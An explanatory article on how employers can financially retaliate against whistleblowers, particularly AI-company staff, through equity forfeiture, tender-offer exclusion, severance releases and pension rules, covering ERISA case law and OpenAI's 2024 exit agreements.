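# Financial retaliation against whistleblowers and the legal protections against it, including for AI staff

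## What staff are owed, and when an employer can still withhold it

A whistleblower is a person, usually a current or former worker, who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation. Some employers dismiss or demote whistleblowers, and most whistleblower law deals with lost jobs. Financial retaliation means withholding, cutting or taking back pay or benefits because someone made a disclosure. It can affect people who have already resigned, because many are still due a pension, a severance payment or shares in the company. Whether the employer can withhold these depends partly on the kind of pay, the wording of the contract and whether the worker made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that a particular law shields. Each law sets its own rules on what the worker must report and to whom.

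Protecting whistleblowers from financial retaliation matters in artificial intelligence because outsiders know little about how companies test their most capable systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower protections among the key instruments for making the industry more transparent. AI companies also pay staff heavily in shares, which are easier to withhold than wages.

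### One engineer's pay, from salary to clawback

An engineer joining an American AI company might earn $557,000 a year, about half in salary and half in shares. That total is the median for engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to self-reported data cited in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The paper, written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, analyses the federal bill of the same name. It puts equity at 44 to 57% of pay.

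**Salary.** The company must pay the engineer for work she has done, but it can refuse her a rise, skip her bonus or dismiss her. Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids. A dismissed whistleblower therefore has to find a law that forbids dismissal for that reason.

**Unvested equity.** Equity is pay in the form of shares or similar claims on the company's value. An option is a right to buy shares at a price set when the company grants it, so it gains value as the shares rise above that price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions. OpenAI has also used profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on part of the company's future profits rather than ordinary shares.

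Such pay vests when it stops depending on further service. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives a typical schedule, that of Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. A quarter of the options Rao received on joining in 2024 vested after a one-year wait, known as a cliff, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years.

On the same schedule, the engineer's first four years of equity would initially be worth about $1.1 million. If the company dismissed her after eleven months, she would keep none of it. If it dismissed her after two years, she would keep half and lose the other half by forfeiture, the loss of pay that the employer has promised but not yet delivered. If the share price had tripled by then, the forfeited half would be worth about $1.7 million, or six years of her salary. The company would not need to invoke any special penalty, because under the terms of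 the grant she would forfeit this equity when her job ended.

Companies can shorten or lengthen this period of exposure. OpenAI recently dropped a rule that new staff had to work six months before any equity vested, as Jacobs reported in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Most of Anthropic's RSUs required both four years' service and a registration statement in force for the company's stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). Until the listing, an employee could complete the required service and still receive no shares from them.

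**Vested equity that she cannot sell.** The engineer owns her shares once they vest, but she has no open market to sell them in while the company is private. Before its listing, Anthropic warned that any transfer of its stock without board approval was void. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's Warning to "Investors"* calls this restriction standard at private companies. Private companies also usually keep a right of first refusal. A holder who finds a buyer must notify the company, which then has perhaps 30 to 60 days to buy the shares itself at the same price.

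In practice, staff wait to sell their shares in a tender offer, an organised sale on terms the company largely controls. In one such sale in 2025, Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, as The Decoder reported in *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 it completed another, worth about $4.66 billion at $25.91 a share, for selected shareholders, including current and former employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

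A company with that much say over who may sell could exclude a critic from a sale. She would still own her shares but could not sell them to pay rent or a lawyer. Exclusion does not always lower the price she eventually gets (Anthropic's shares listed at $83 seven months after the April sale), but someone who has just lost her salary may not be able to wait. Some contracts also let the company cancel or buy back vested equity, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024.

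**Severance.** American law generally leaves severance pay to the contract, and senior executives often negotiate it in advance. According to a second Financial Express article, *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Rao would receive twelve months' salary, payments for health cover and some extra vesting if Anthropic dismissed him without cause or if he left for good reason. But an employer that treats a disclosure as a breach of confidentiality may say it dismissed the employee for cause and refuse the whole package.

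An ordinary engineer is more likely to have no promise of severance. When she leaves, the company offers her money to sign a release, an agreement to give up her legal claims against it. The same document may contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company, even truthfully. She has to decide just as her salary stops, and if she refuses to sign, she gets no severance.

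An employer has the least control over an AI engineer's **pension**. Anthropic's *Form 5500* (2025), an annual return that benefit plans file with the US government, shows that its retirement plan is a 401(k), an individual savings account into which both worker and employer can pay. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs such plans, what the engineer pays in from her salary belongs to her at once, but the employer's contributions may vest over several years. Financial Express lists a $14,000 retirement contribution in 2025 for each of three top Anthropic executives. This best-protected part of an AI engineer's pay is thus likely to be small compared with her equity, whereas someone who has spent thirty years at a manufacturer may have most of her wealth in a pension.

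**Pay already received.** A clawback is a demand that an employee return pay she already has. A common example is a signing bonus that she must repay if she leaves within a year. Because she has the money, the company has to persuade her, sue her or deduct the amount from something it still owes her. This makes a clawback harder to enforce than a forfeiture, but the prospect of a lawsuit can be frightening even when the employer would probably lose.

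### Punishing a disclosure and preventing one

An employer can use any of these kinds of pay to punish a whistleblower or to stop someone from becoming one. American law deals with these two uses separately.

Suppose the engineer reports a problem and the company dismisses her, so she forfeits her unvested shares. She may have a retaliation claim, but to win she must show that a law protected her disclosure and that the disclosure contributed to her loss. Suppose a colleague knows about the same problem, reads the non-disparagement clause in his severance agreement and says nothing. He has no claim under an ordinary retaliation law because he made no disclosure for the company to retaliate against.

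Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. As Gitau and colleagues explain, the SEC does not have to show that a restriction stopped a particular employee from reporting, and it has repeatedly used the rule against contract terms that could discourage reports. The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it may not cover a clause that discourages staff from telling another agency about a dangerous model.

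The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would stop an employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues object that this helps only people who know their rights and are willing to take the risk. They want the bill to forbid confidentiality clauses that deter reporting, following the model of Rule 21F-17. They also believe that more employees stay silent because of such clauses than come forward despite them. This is plausible, but people who never report are hard to count.

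### Why a report of danger may have no protection

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employers. Congress has passed separate statutes, often after a scandal in the industry concerned, and each covers only certain workers and certain kinds of reports. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Another statute protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule.

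An engineer at a private AI company has no equally broad federal protection. Suppose she finds that a model gives useful help to people trying to make a biological weapon, and that her managers plan to release it anyway. If the release breaks no law, her report may not qualify for protection under any federal statute. If the company has also told investors that the model passed its safety tests, she may have a securities violation to report, but her protection would depend on the misleading statement rather than the weapons risk.

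The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would narrow this gap by protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers from AI, as well as reports of violations of federal law. Congress had not passed it when Gitau and colleagues published their analysis in July 2026. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, gives some AI staff whistleblower protections.

### How much AI staff have at stake

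The $557,000 median covers one year's pay and comes from people who chose to report their own. Company filings are firmer evidence, and they suggest that the equity share can be higher still. OpenAI's British subsidiary recorded £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in share-based pay for 2025, for an average of 110 staff (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Shares therefore made up about 65% of the subsidiary's staff costs. For OpenAI as a whole, stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Both sets of figures are accounting costs averaged over a workforce, so they reveal little about a typical engineer's pay.

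Annual pay also understates what a whistleblower could lose, because equity builds up over several years and can rise in price before it vests. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the other $46 billion depended on further service. Staff also held RSUs for 1.03 billion shares whose service condition they had not yet met, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). Those shares were worth roughly another $85 billion at the listing price of $83. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the time.

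How that wealth divides among individuals is much less certain. IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* that Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 Anthropic employees held equity worth more than $1 million at the listing, and about 600 held more than $100 million. Hill modeled these numbers, and Anthropic's filing does not give individual holdings. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, also said that very few staff had left Anthropic and that they knew what they could lose by leaving. This is one dealer's impression and was about resigning, but a whistleblower who expects to be dismissed faces much the same loss.

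### Which AI companies have publicly traded shares

A stock market listing changes how staff can sell their shares and which laws protect them. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have been public for years. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, listed on the Nasdaq in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November. OpenAI remains private and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, its staff can in practice sell shares only at arranged sales. One in October 2025 raised about $6.6 billion for current and former employees, Dagens PS reported in *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026).

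Anthropic's staff can now sell shares on the open market, with limits on when and how much. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders agreed to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for up to 180 days after the listing. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and The Business Times reports that they can sell up to another 35% after the company's 2026 results. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. An employee who suddenly needs money for a lawyer may therefore still have to wait. But because the timetable applies to everyone, the company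 has less room to exclude one person than it would in a tender offer. The listing does not protect unvested shares.

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley now covers Anthropic's staff because they work for a publicly traded company. It mostly does not cover OpenAI's staff, although some might be helped by the Supreme Court's ruling in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that the section also protects employees of a public company's contractors. The section covers reports of fraud, so an engineer at either company whose only concern is that a model is dangerous gains little from a stock market listing.

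## Pensions, health cover and other benefits

Before Congress passed ERISA in 1974, an employer could write a pension plan that paid nothing to a worker who lost his job a month before retirement. Some plans also contained "bad boy" clauses, which cancelled the pension of anyone who joined a competitor or committed misconduct. ERISA largely ended both practices for ordinary private-sector pensions. It gives weaker protection to executives' deferred pay and to health cover, and none to most bonuses and shares.

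### When a pension becomes safe

The U.S. Code sets minimum vesting schedules for the employer's share of a pension. These differ between traditional pensions, which promise an income in retirement, and individual accounts such as a 401(k). An employer can let its share vest all at once, after no more than five years' service in a traditional pension or three in an individual account. Or it can let the share vest gradually, at least this fast:

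| Years of service | Traditional pension | Individual account |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

A year of service is a twelve-month period in which the employee works at least 1,000 hours. A full-time employee reaches that total in about 25 weeks, so she can complete her fifth year, for vesting purposes, about halfway through it. If her employer waits until the anniversary to dismiss her, it may be too late to stop her benefits from vesting.

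In 1986 Hazen Paper, a Massachusetts company, dismissed its technical director, Walter Biggins, a few weeks before his pension would have vested after ten years. He and the company had been arguing about his pay and a confidentiality agreement. A jury found that the company had unlawfully interfered with his pension. In 1993, when ruling on his separate age-discrimination claim, the Supreme Court agreed that dismissing someone to stop a pension vesting violates ERISA. Congress had by then shortened the maximum vesting period, so employers can now use this tactic only in an employee's first few years.

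Once a benefit vests, the employer cannot cancel it as a punishment. The statute lists the few permitted reductions. For example, a plan can stop paying a pensioner who returns to work for the same employer, and some benefits can end at death. The list does not include misconduct or disclosing company secrets. If a company dismisses an engineer after ten years for leaking documents, it still owes her the vested pension, even if the dismissal was lawful.

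These plans can still include bad boy clauses if they vest faster than the law requires. The employer can attach conditions to the extra part, as the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accepted in *Hummell v. S. E. Rykoff & Co.* (1980). Suppose an employer pays $14,000 a year into an engineer's account and lets it vest fully after one year, but a misconduct clause can reduce her share to the legal minimum, which rises with years of service. After three years the account holds $42,000 of the employer's money, ignoring investment returns. The law protects 40% of that, or $16,800, so the clause could take the other $25,200. After six years the law protects all of the employer's contributions, so the clause could no longer take any of them.

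The company also cannot amend the vesting schedule to reduce the percentage an employee has already vested, and anyone with three years' service can choose to stay on the old schedule.

ERISA protects only the pension an employee has earned so far, which can be much less than the one she expected. Under a plan that pays 1.5% of final salary for each year of service, a 50-year-old with twenty years' service and a salary of $100,000 has earned $30,000 a year from age 65. If she stayed until 65, with rises of 3% a year, her pension would be about $82,000 a year, so dismissal at 50 would cost her about $52,000 a year.

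### Top-hat plans for senior staff

ERISA's vesting rules do not apply to "top-hat" plans, which are unfunded plans that an employer maintains mainly to provide deferred pay to "a select group of management or highly compensated employees". "Unfunded" means the company sets no money aside beyond the reach of its creditors, so the executive has only the company's promise to pay. Congress assumed that these employees could bargain for their own protection.

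A top-hat plan can therefore contain a bad boy clause that cancels an executive's entire benefit, including salary the executive chose to defer. State contract law mostly determines whether the company can enforce the clause. So a chief scientist who has deferred $2 million of pay over a decade may have less protection for that money than a technician has for a 401(k).

Courts disagree about how select the group must be. In *Demery v. Extebank* (2000), the Second Circuit accepted a plan open to about 15% of a bank's employees but thought this was probably near the limit. If a company opens its plan too widely, the plan loses the exemption and the ordinary vesting rules apply. Even a genuine top-hat plan is still subject to section 510, ERISA's main rule against retaliation.

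### Dismissal to prevent a benefit

Section 510 (*29 USC 1140*) has two parts. The first makes it unlawful to dismiss, fine, discipline or discriminate against a member of a benefit plan for using her rights under it, or "for the purpose of interfering with the attainment of any right" she might gain. Murray (2018), in *Guidance for Employers on ERISA Discrimination, Retaliation, and Whistleblower Claims*, explains that this ban covers vested and unvested benefits, and that an employer can violate it by acting against a single person. In rulings quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2005), appeal courts describe the section's main aim as stopping employers from dismissing or harassing staff to keep them from their benefits.

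It is hard to prove that an employer dismissed someone to limit their pension. Every dismissal stops a pension from building up, so courts require evidence that the employer wanted that result. In *Dister v. Continental Group* (1988), the employee lost his job about four months before he would have qualified for a richer pension. The Second Circuit found the timing suspicious but ruled for the company because he could not discredit its explanation that it was cutting costs and reorganising. Workers at Continental Can, part of the same group, had much better evidence. Company records showed that managers had tracked which workers were close to qualifying for costly pensions and planned layoffs to avoid paying them. The company settled for $415 million.

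This requirement is hard for a whistleblower to meet. A company that dismissed her for reporting a dangerous product did not necessarily do so to save money on her pension. Her best evidence of retaliation may even weaken her claim of interference. She needs evidence that the pension was also a motive, such as an email about what it would cost to keep her until it vested. Otherwise she must rely on a law that protects the report itself.

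### Reporting a problem with the plan

The second part of section 510 forbids anyone to dismiss or discriminate against a person because she "has given information or has testified or is about to testify" in an inquiry or proceeding relating to ERISA. She need not belong to the plan, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Participants' Rights* (2025), but the information must concern employee benefits. The protection may therefore cover an accountant who reports that managers are taking money from the pension fund, but it does not cover an engineer who reports that an AI model helps people make weapons.

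Appeal courts have split over whether an accountant who complains to her manager without being asked has given information in an "inquiry".

The Fifth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits have protected unprompted internal complaints. In *Hashimoto v. Bank of Hawaii* (1993), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that an employee would normally raise a problem with the plan's managers first. If the law protected her only once a formal inquiry began, the employer could dismiss her before then. The Seventh Circuit reached the same result in *George v. Junior Achievement of Central Indiana* (2012), where an executive had found that his employer was not paying money into his retirement and health accounts. The court considered the statute's wording ambiguous and chose the reading that protected employees.

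The Third, Fourth and Sixth Circuits have read the words more narrowly. In *Edwards v. A. H. Cornell & Son* (2010), a personnel director told managers that the company was misleading employees about the cost of health cover. The Third Circuit held that she had made a complaint but had not taken part in an inquiry. In *Sexton v. Panel Processing* (2014), the Sixth Circuit ruled against a manager who had emailed the chairman to say that the company was violating ERISA. The court pointed out that Congress had written other employment laws more broadly, to protect anyone who opposes an unlawful practice.

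The Second Circuit takes a middle position. In *Nicolaou v. Horizon Media* (2005), it held that an informal meeting could count as an inquiry if the employer had called it to obtain information about the problem.

The narrow reading fits the statute's wording better, but it perversely protects an employee who answers an auditor's question and may not protect the colleague whose complaint brought the auditor in. The Supreme Court declined to hear both *Edwards* and *Sexton*. For now, an employee in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings apply, can complain to her manager with more confidence that she is protected than one in Pennsylvania or Ohio.

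State law may not fill the gap, because ERISA overrides many state claims about benefits. In *Ingersoll-Rand v. McClendon* (1990), a man dismissed four months before his pension vested sued under Texas law, and the Supreme Court held that ERISA barred the claim. The narrow reading of section 510 can occasionally help an employee keep a case in state court. Karen King had objected when Marriott moved millions of dollars out of its employees' medical plan. In 2003 the Fourth Circuit held that section 510 did not cover her complaints, so it sent her wrongful-dismissal case back to state court, as she had wanted.

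### Losing health cover

Most Americans of working age get health insurance through their own job or a relative's, so a dismissal can end cover for a whole family. Under ERISA, health cover is a welfare benefit with no vesting schedule, so an employer can reduce or end the plan unless it has promised otherwise.

The Supreme Court considered whether section 510 protects benefits that never vest in *Inter-Modal Rail Employees Association v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1997). The workers moved cargo at a Los Angeles rail yard for a subsidiary of the railway. The railway gave the work to an outside contractor, and workers who wanted to stay had to join the contractor, which offered worse pension and welfare benefits. They alleged that the railway made the change to avoid paying for their benefits. The Ninth Circuit let the pension claim proceed but rejected the claim about health and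 other welfare benefits because those do not vest.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Section 510 protects rights under a "plan", which ERISA defines to include welfare plans. The Court accepted that an employer can change or abolish a welfare plan, but only by following the plan's own procedure for amendments. It cannot leave the plan in place and dismiss people to avoid paying their benefits. The Court did not decide whether the railway had done this, and sent the case back.

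An employer can still cut benefits sharply by formally amending the plan. In *McGann v. H & H Music* (1991), an employee told his employer that he had AIDS. The company then cut the plan's lifetime limit for AIDS treatment from $1 million to $5,000. The Fifth Circuit found no violation, because the new limit applied to everyone in the plan and the employee could not show that the company had aimed it at him. Later disability and health insurance laws would restrict such a change, but section 510 still does little to prevent a cut that affects the whole workforce.

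A dismissed employee can usually keep her group health cover for up to 18 months under COBRA, a federal law that applies to employers with at least twenty staff. But she may have to pay the full cost plus 2%. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF, so she would pay about $2,300 a month, just as her salary stopped. An employer can also refuse COBRA cover to someone it dismissed for "gross misconduct", which the law does not define. A company that treats a disclosure as theft of secrets may try to use this exception.

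### Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco company

Jeffrey Wigand's case shows how much leverage health cover can give an employer. Wigand earned about $300,000 a year as head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson until it dismissed him in March 1993. His severance package included pay and health cover for his family. One of his daughters had spina bifida and needed expensive daily care.

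Later that year the company sued Wigand, alleging he had broken his confidentiality agreement by discussing his severance terms with another employee. The suit put his pay and health cover at risk. Marie Brenner reported in Vanity Fair in May 1996 that he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement because he was afraid of losing the health cover.

Wigand had not yet spoken publicly about the company, so the pressure served to keep him quiet rather than to punish a disclosure. It worked until 1994, when he began secretly advising the Food and Drug Administration, which was investigating the industry. In 1995 he gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes* and testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against tobacco companies. Brown & Williamson sued him again but dropped the case in 1997 as part of the industry's settlement talks with the states. By then he was a schoolteacher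 earning about a tenth of his old salary.

A parent in his position would have more options today. Since 2014, insurers have had to accept people with existing illnesses, so a sick child can still be insured after a parent loses an employer's plan. The insurance still costs money, so a severance package that pays for health cover remains a powerful reason to sign. A contract negotiated with one executive may fall outside ERISA, which would leave her with contract law and whatever whistleblower statute applies.

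### Is Morgan Stanley's deferred pay a pension?

ERISA's protections apply only to pay from a pension or welfare plan, so companies have good reason to describe deferred pay as a bonus. Former Morgan Stanley financial advisers have argued for years that their deferred pay was a pension.

Morgan Stanley pays its advisers a salary and a share of the revenue they bring in. It defers between 1.5% and 15.5% of that share, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *2025-03A* (2025), an advisory opinion that the firm requested. A quarter of the deferred pay becomes stock that vests four years after the grant, and the rest becomes a cash award that vests after six. An adviser who resigns normally loses any award that has not vested.

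She also loses the award if she discloses confidential information or disparages the firm before the payment date. If the firm dismisses her without alleging such a breach, she keeps the award and receives it on the original date. Whether she gets several years of deferred pay can therefore depend on the reason the firm gives for her departure. The Labor Department expressly took no view on whether the non-disparagement condition was reasonable.

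ERISA counts a plan as a pension plan if it "results in a deferral of income" until employment ends or later. A Labor Department regulation excludes bonuses, unless the employer systematically defers them until people leave or uses them to provide retirement income. The advisers argue that they had already earned the money and that the programme sometimes pays people after they have left. If they are right, ERISA's vesting rules could forbid the forfeitures. Morgan Stanley could still argue that the programme is a top-hat plan.

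Matthew Shafer, one of the advisers, left for a competitor in 2018 and sued in 2020, claiming more than $500,000. A federal judge in New York found in November 2023, and again a year later, that ERISA governed the programme, according to Miller Chevalier's *Sheresky v. US* (2025), a complaint by two of Shafer's fellow plaintiffs. But the judge sent the claims to private arbitration. Morgan Stanley tried to have the ERISA finding overturned, and in July 2025 the Second Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction, according to Financial Planning's *Aiming to get deferred comp ruling overturned, Morgan Stanley misses* (2025). The appeal court did not decide whether the finding was correct.

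Hundreds of former advisers took their claims to arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch Pay Plans Land in Legal Spotlight* reported that Morgan Stanley had won several of these cases and that many others were pending.

In September 2025 the Labor Department sided with the firm. It reasoned that the programme was meant to keep advisers and reward good conduct, that the firm told them every year that it was not a retirement plan, and that most payments went to people who still worked there. Former employees had received only 8.2% of the stock and 14.7% of the cash.

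Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they count only awards that the firm paid, and the firm cancels the awards of most people who resign. When more leavers forfeit their awards, leavers receive a smaller share of the payments, and the programme looks less like a pension. The department also relied on facts that Morgan Stanley supplied, and it acknowledged that it does not usually give opinions on such factual questions.

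Two advisers sued to have the opinion set aside. They complained that Morgan Stanley had sought it without telling them, in order to get around the New York judge's rulings. In March 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the opinion was not a final decision and had not harmed the advisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOL Seeks to Toss Suit Over Advisory Opinion on Morgan Stanley* (2026).

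A more authoritative ruling came the next month, in a case about a similar programme at Merrill Lynch. Kelly Milligan had resigned in 2021 to help found a competitor, and lost cash awards that took eight years to vest. The Fourth Circuit ruled unanimously that the awards were bonuses. Judge Wynn (2026), in *Milligan v. Merrill Lynch*, listed six questions that can help a court decide:

- Is the plan open to all staff, or only to some?
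- Does it use money that the employee would otherwise receive at once?
- Does the employer set real money aside?
- Can employees choose to delay payment until they leave?
- Does the employer present the plan as retirement income?
- Does the firm's performance affect the payments?

Merrill Lynch gave the awards only to advisers who brought in enough revenue. It recorded them in a notional account and had to pay them soon after they vested. About 92% of the people who received payments between 2018 and 2024 were current employees. By contrast, in *Tolbert v. RBC Capital Markets* (2014), the Fifth Circuit had ruled that RBC's plan, which let staff defer their own pay and choose to receive it after leaving, was a pension plan.

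The ruling in *Milligan* binds federal courts in only five states, from Maryland to South Carolina, and not in New York. But Morgan Stanley's programme resembles Merrill Lynch's on most of these points, and Wynn cited the Labor Department's opinion with approval, so the advisers now have the weaker argument. An employer can improve its position partly through the wording of its documents. Gibson Dunn's *Fourth Circuit Provides Helpful Guidance for Employers* (2026) suggests that companies check whether their documents consistently describe such awards as bonuses or retention pay rather than as savings or deferred compensation.

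The same reasoning would probably keep most AI company equity outside ERISA. RSUs that vest over four years reward people for staying, and they usually turn into shares while the holder still works at the company. An engineer who loses them after a disclosure would have to look outside ERISA for protection.

### Public employees

ERISA does not cover government pension plans. Federal employees rely instead on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which forbids managers from taking or threatening a "personnel action" because of a protected disclosure. Personnel actions include decisions about pay, benefits and awards, so an employee who keeps her job but loses a bonus can still bring a claim.

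Dismissal does not cancel a vested federal pension. Under a law passed in 1954 after the Alger Hiss affair, a federal employee forfeits it only if convicted of one of a short list of crimes, mostly concerning national security, or in a few related situations such as fleeing abroad to avoid prosecution. The list includes treason, espionage and disclosing classified information, so a whistleblower who gives secret documents to a journalist could lose her pension as well as go to prison.

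Dismissal shortly before an employee qualifies for a full pension can still cost them a lot of money. In March 2018 the Justice Department dismissed Andrew McCabe, the former deputy director of the FBI, a little over a day before he turned 50 and would have been able to retire on a full, immediate pension. He kept a pension, but a smaller one that would start years later.

McCabe's case did not involve whistleblowing. The department accused him of misleading investigators about a disclosure he had authorised to a newspaper. He denied misleading them and sued, arguing that President Trump had wanted him out for political reasons. In a settlement in October 2021, more than three years after he had missed qualifying for his full pension by a day, the government restored it and paid him about $200,000 in missed payments.

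The government has also tried to cut a pension it was already paying. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, appeared in a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could have reduced his retirement rank and pay, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026). This case was also about speech, since Kelly was stating a view of the law rather than reporting wrongdoing.

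In February 2026 Judge Richard Leon blocked the proceedings, finding that an attempt to cut Kelly's benefits probably violated the First Amendment, as Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Can't Punish Mark Kelly for 'Illegal Orders' Video* (2026) reported. The government appealed. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). The order was still in force in mid-September, RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) reported. Kelly has kept his full pension, but the order is temporary and he has not yet won the case. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an employee of a private company could not use his argument against her employer.

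## Company equity and the OpenAI exit agreements

Because ERISA does not protect most AI company equity, the safety of an engineer's shares depends on the terms of the documents that grant them. Companies rarely publish these documents, but in May 2024 Vox obtained a large set of OpenAI's. OpenAI had been using equity that staff had already earned as leverage to stop them criticising the company after they left. It gave up most of the powers that let it do this within about five weeks, but it could still change some of the rules that replaced them.

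### The terms staff signed

Many OpenAI employees earned more in profit participation units than in salary. Under the paperwork they signed when they joined, OpenAI would cancel their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Such releases usually cover only legal claims, and employees did not see the actual release until they left, so even a careful new employee could have taken the requirement for a formality.

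Vox reported that OpenAI offered departing employees only the units they had already earned, with no extra payment for signing the release. This gave the employees an argument that the agreement was unenforceable.

Besides settling claims, the release barred departing employees, for the rest of their lives, from criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed (Piper, 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*). *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes clauses that ban "disparaging" and "derogatory" statements likely to harm the company's reputation, as well as defamatory ones. A derogatory statement can be true, so an engineer who accurately said that OpenAI had rushed a safety test could have breached the agreement. She would then have been liable, without limit, for the resulting damage to OpenAI.

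The post also argued that a "non-interference" clause banned anything that might damage OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it only stopped departing employees from taking the company's business relationships. The wording supports Hilton's reading, since it refers to relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and similar groups. But the non-disparagement clause was broad enough by itself to silence most critics.

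Departing employees who refused to sign the exit agreement could lose all their vested units, as could those who signed and later broke it. The threat therefore lasted as long as they held the units. Another clause let OpenAI reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". This was especially dangerous for whistleblowers, because the company could have dismissed them and cancelled their equity without offering an exit agreement. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

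OpenAI could also force former employees to sell their units. The terms of Aestas, a company OpenAI had set up to manage share sales, allowed it to buy back a leaver's units at any time for their "fair market value", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Staff had sent the US tax authority a form valuing each new grant at $0, and some asked whether the company could take their units for nothing. Profit interests are commonly valued at $0 when granted because they give the holder a share only of future gains, so they can be worth more later. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. Even at a fair price, a forced sale would have denied the holder any later rise in value.

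OpenAI also decided who could take part in its tender offers. After one departing employee refused to sign the first agreement he received and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that, unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Even departing employees who signed had to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI", to sell.

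Most departing employees signed, and some had very little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the onboarding paperwork allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, and the company said it required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a complex contract that could cost millions of dollars.

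### Why a ban on selling can be nearly as bad as cancellation

Suppose OpenAI excludes a former employee from its tender offers, and she holds units worth $2 million at the latest tender price. She has no other practical way to sell them, and a bank is unlikely to lend against an asset she cannot transfer. The units could in principle pay her a share of profits, but OpenAI was making large losses.

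She would have to wait until OpenAI listed its shares or someone bought the company, and throughout that time OpenAI could truthfully say it had not cancelled her equity. If she sees an even chance of a listing in five years at today's price, expects nothing otherwise, and discounts future money by 15% a year for risk and delay, her $2 million in units is worth about $500,000 to her now.

OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025, so someone who missed a sale in 2024 and sold a year later could have made much more money because of the delay, though she could not have known this in advance.

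OpenAI's ordinary rules for selling equity already favoured current employees over former ones. CNBC found that the company had held three tender offers by June 2024 and that former employees typically sold months after current employees. In at least two of the offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million each, against $10 million for current employees. A former employee with $10 million in units would therefore have needed five offers to sell them all, and OpenAI planned only about one a year.

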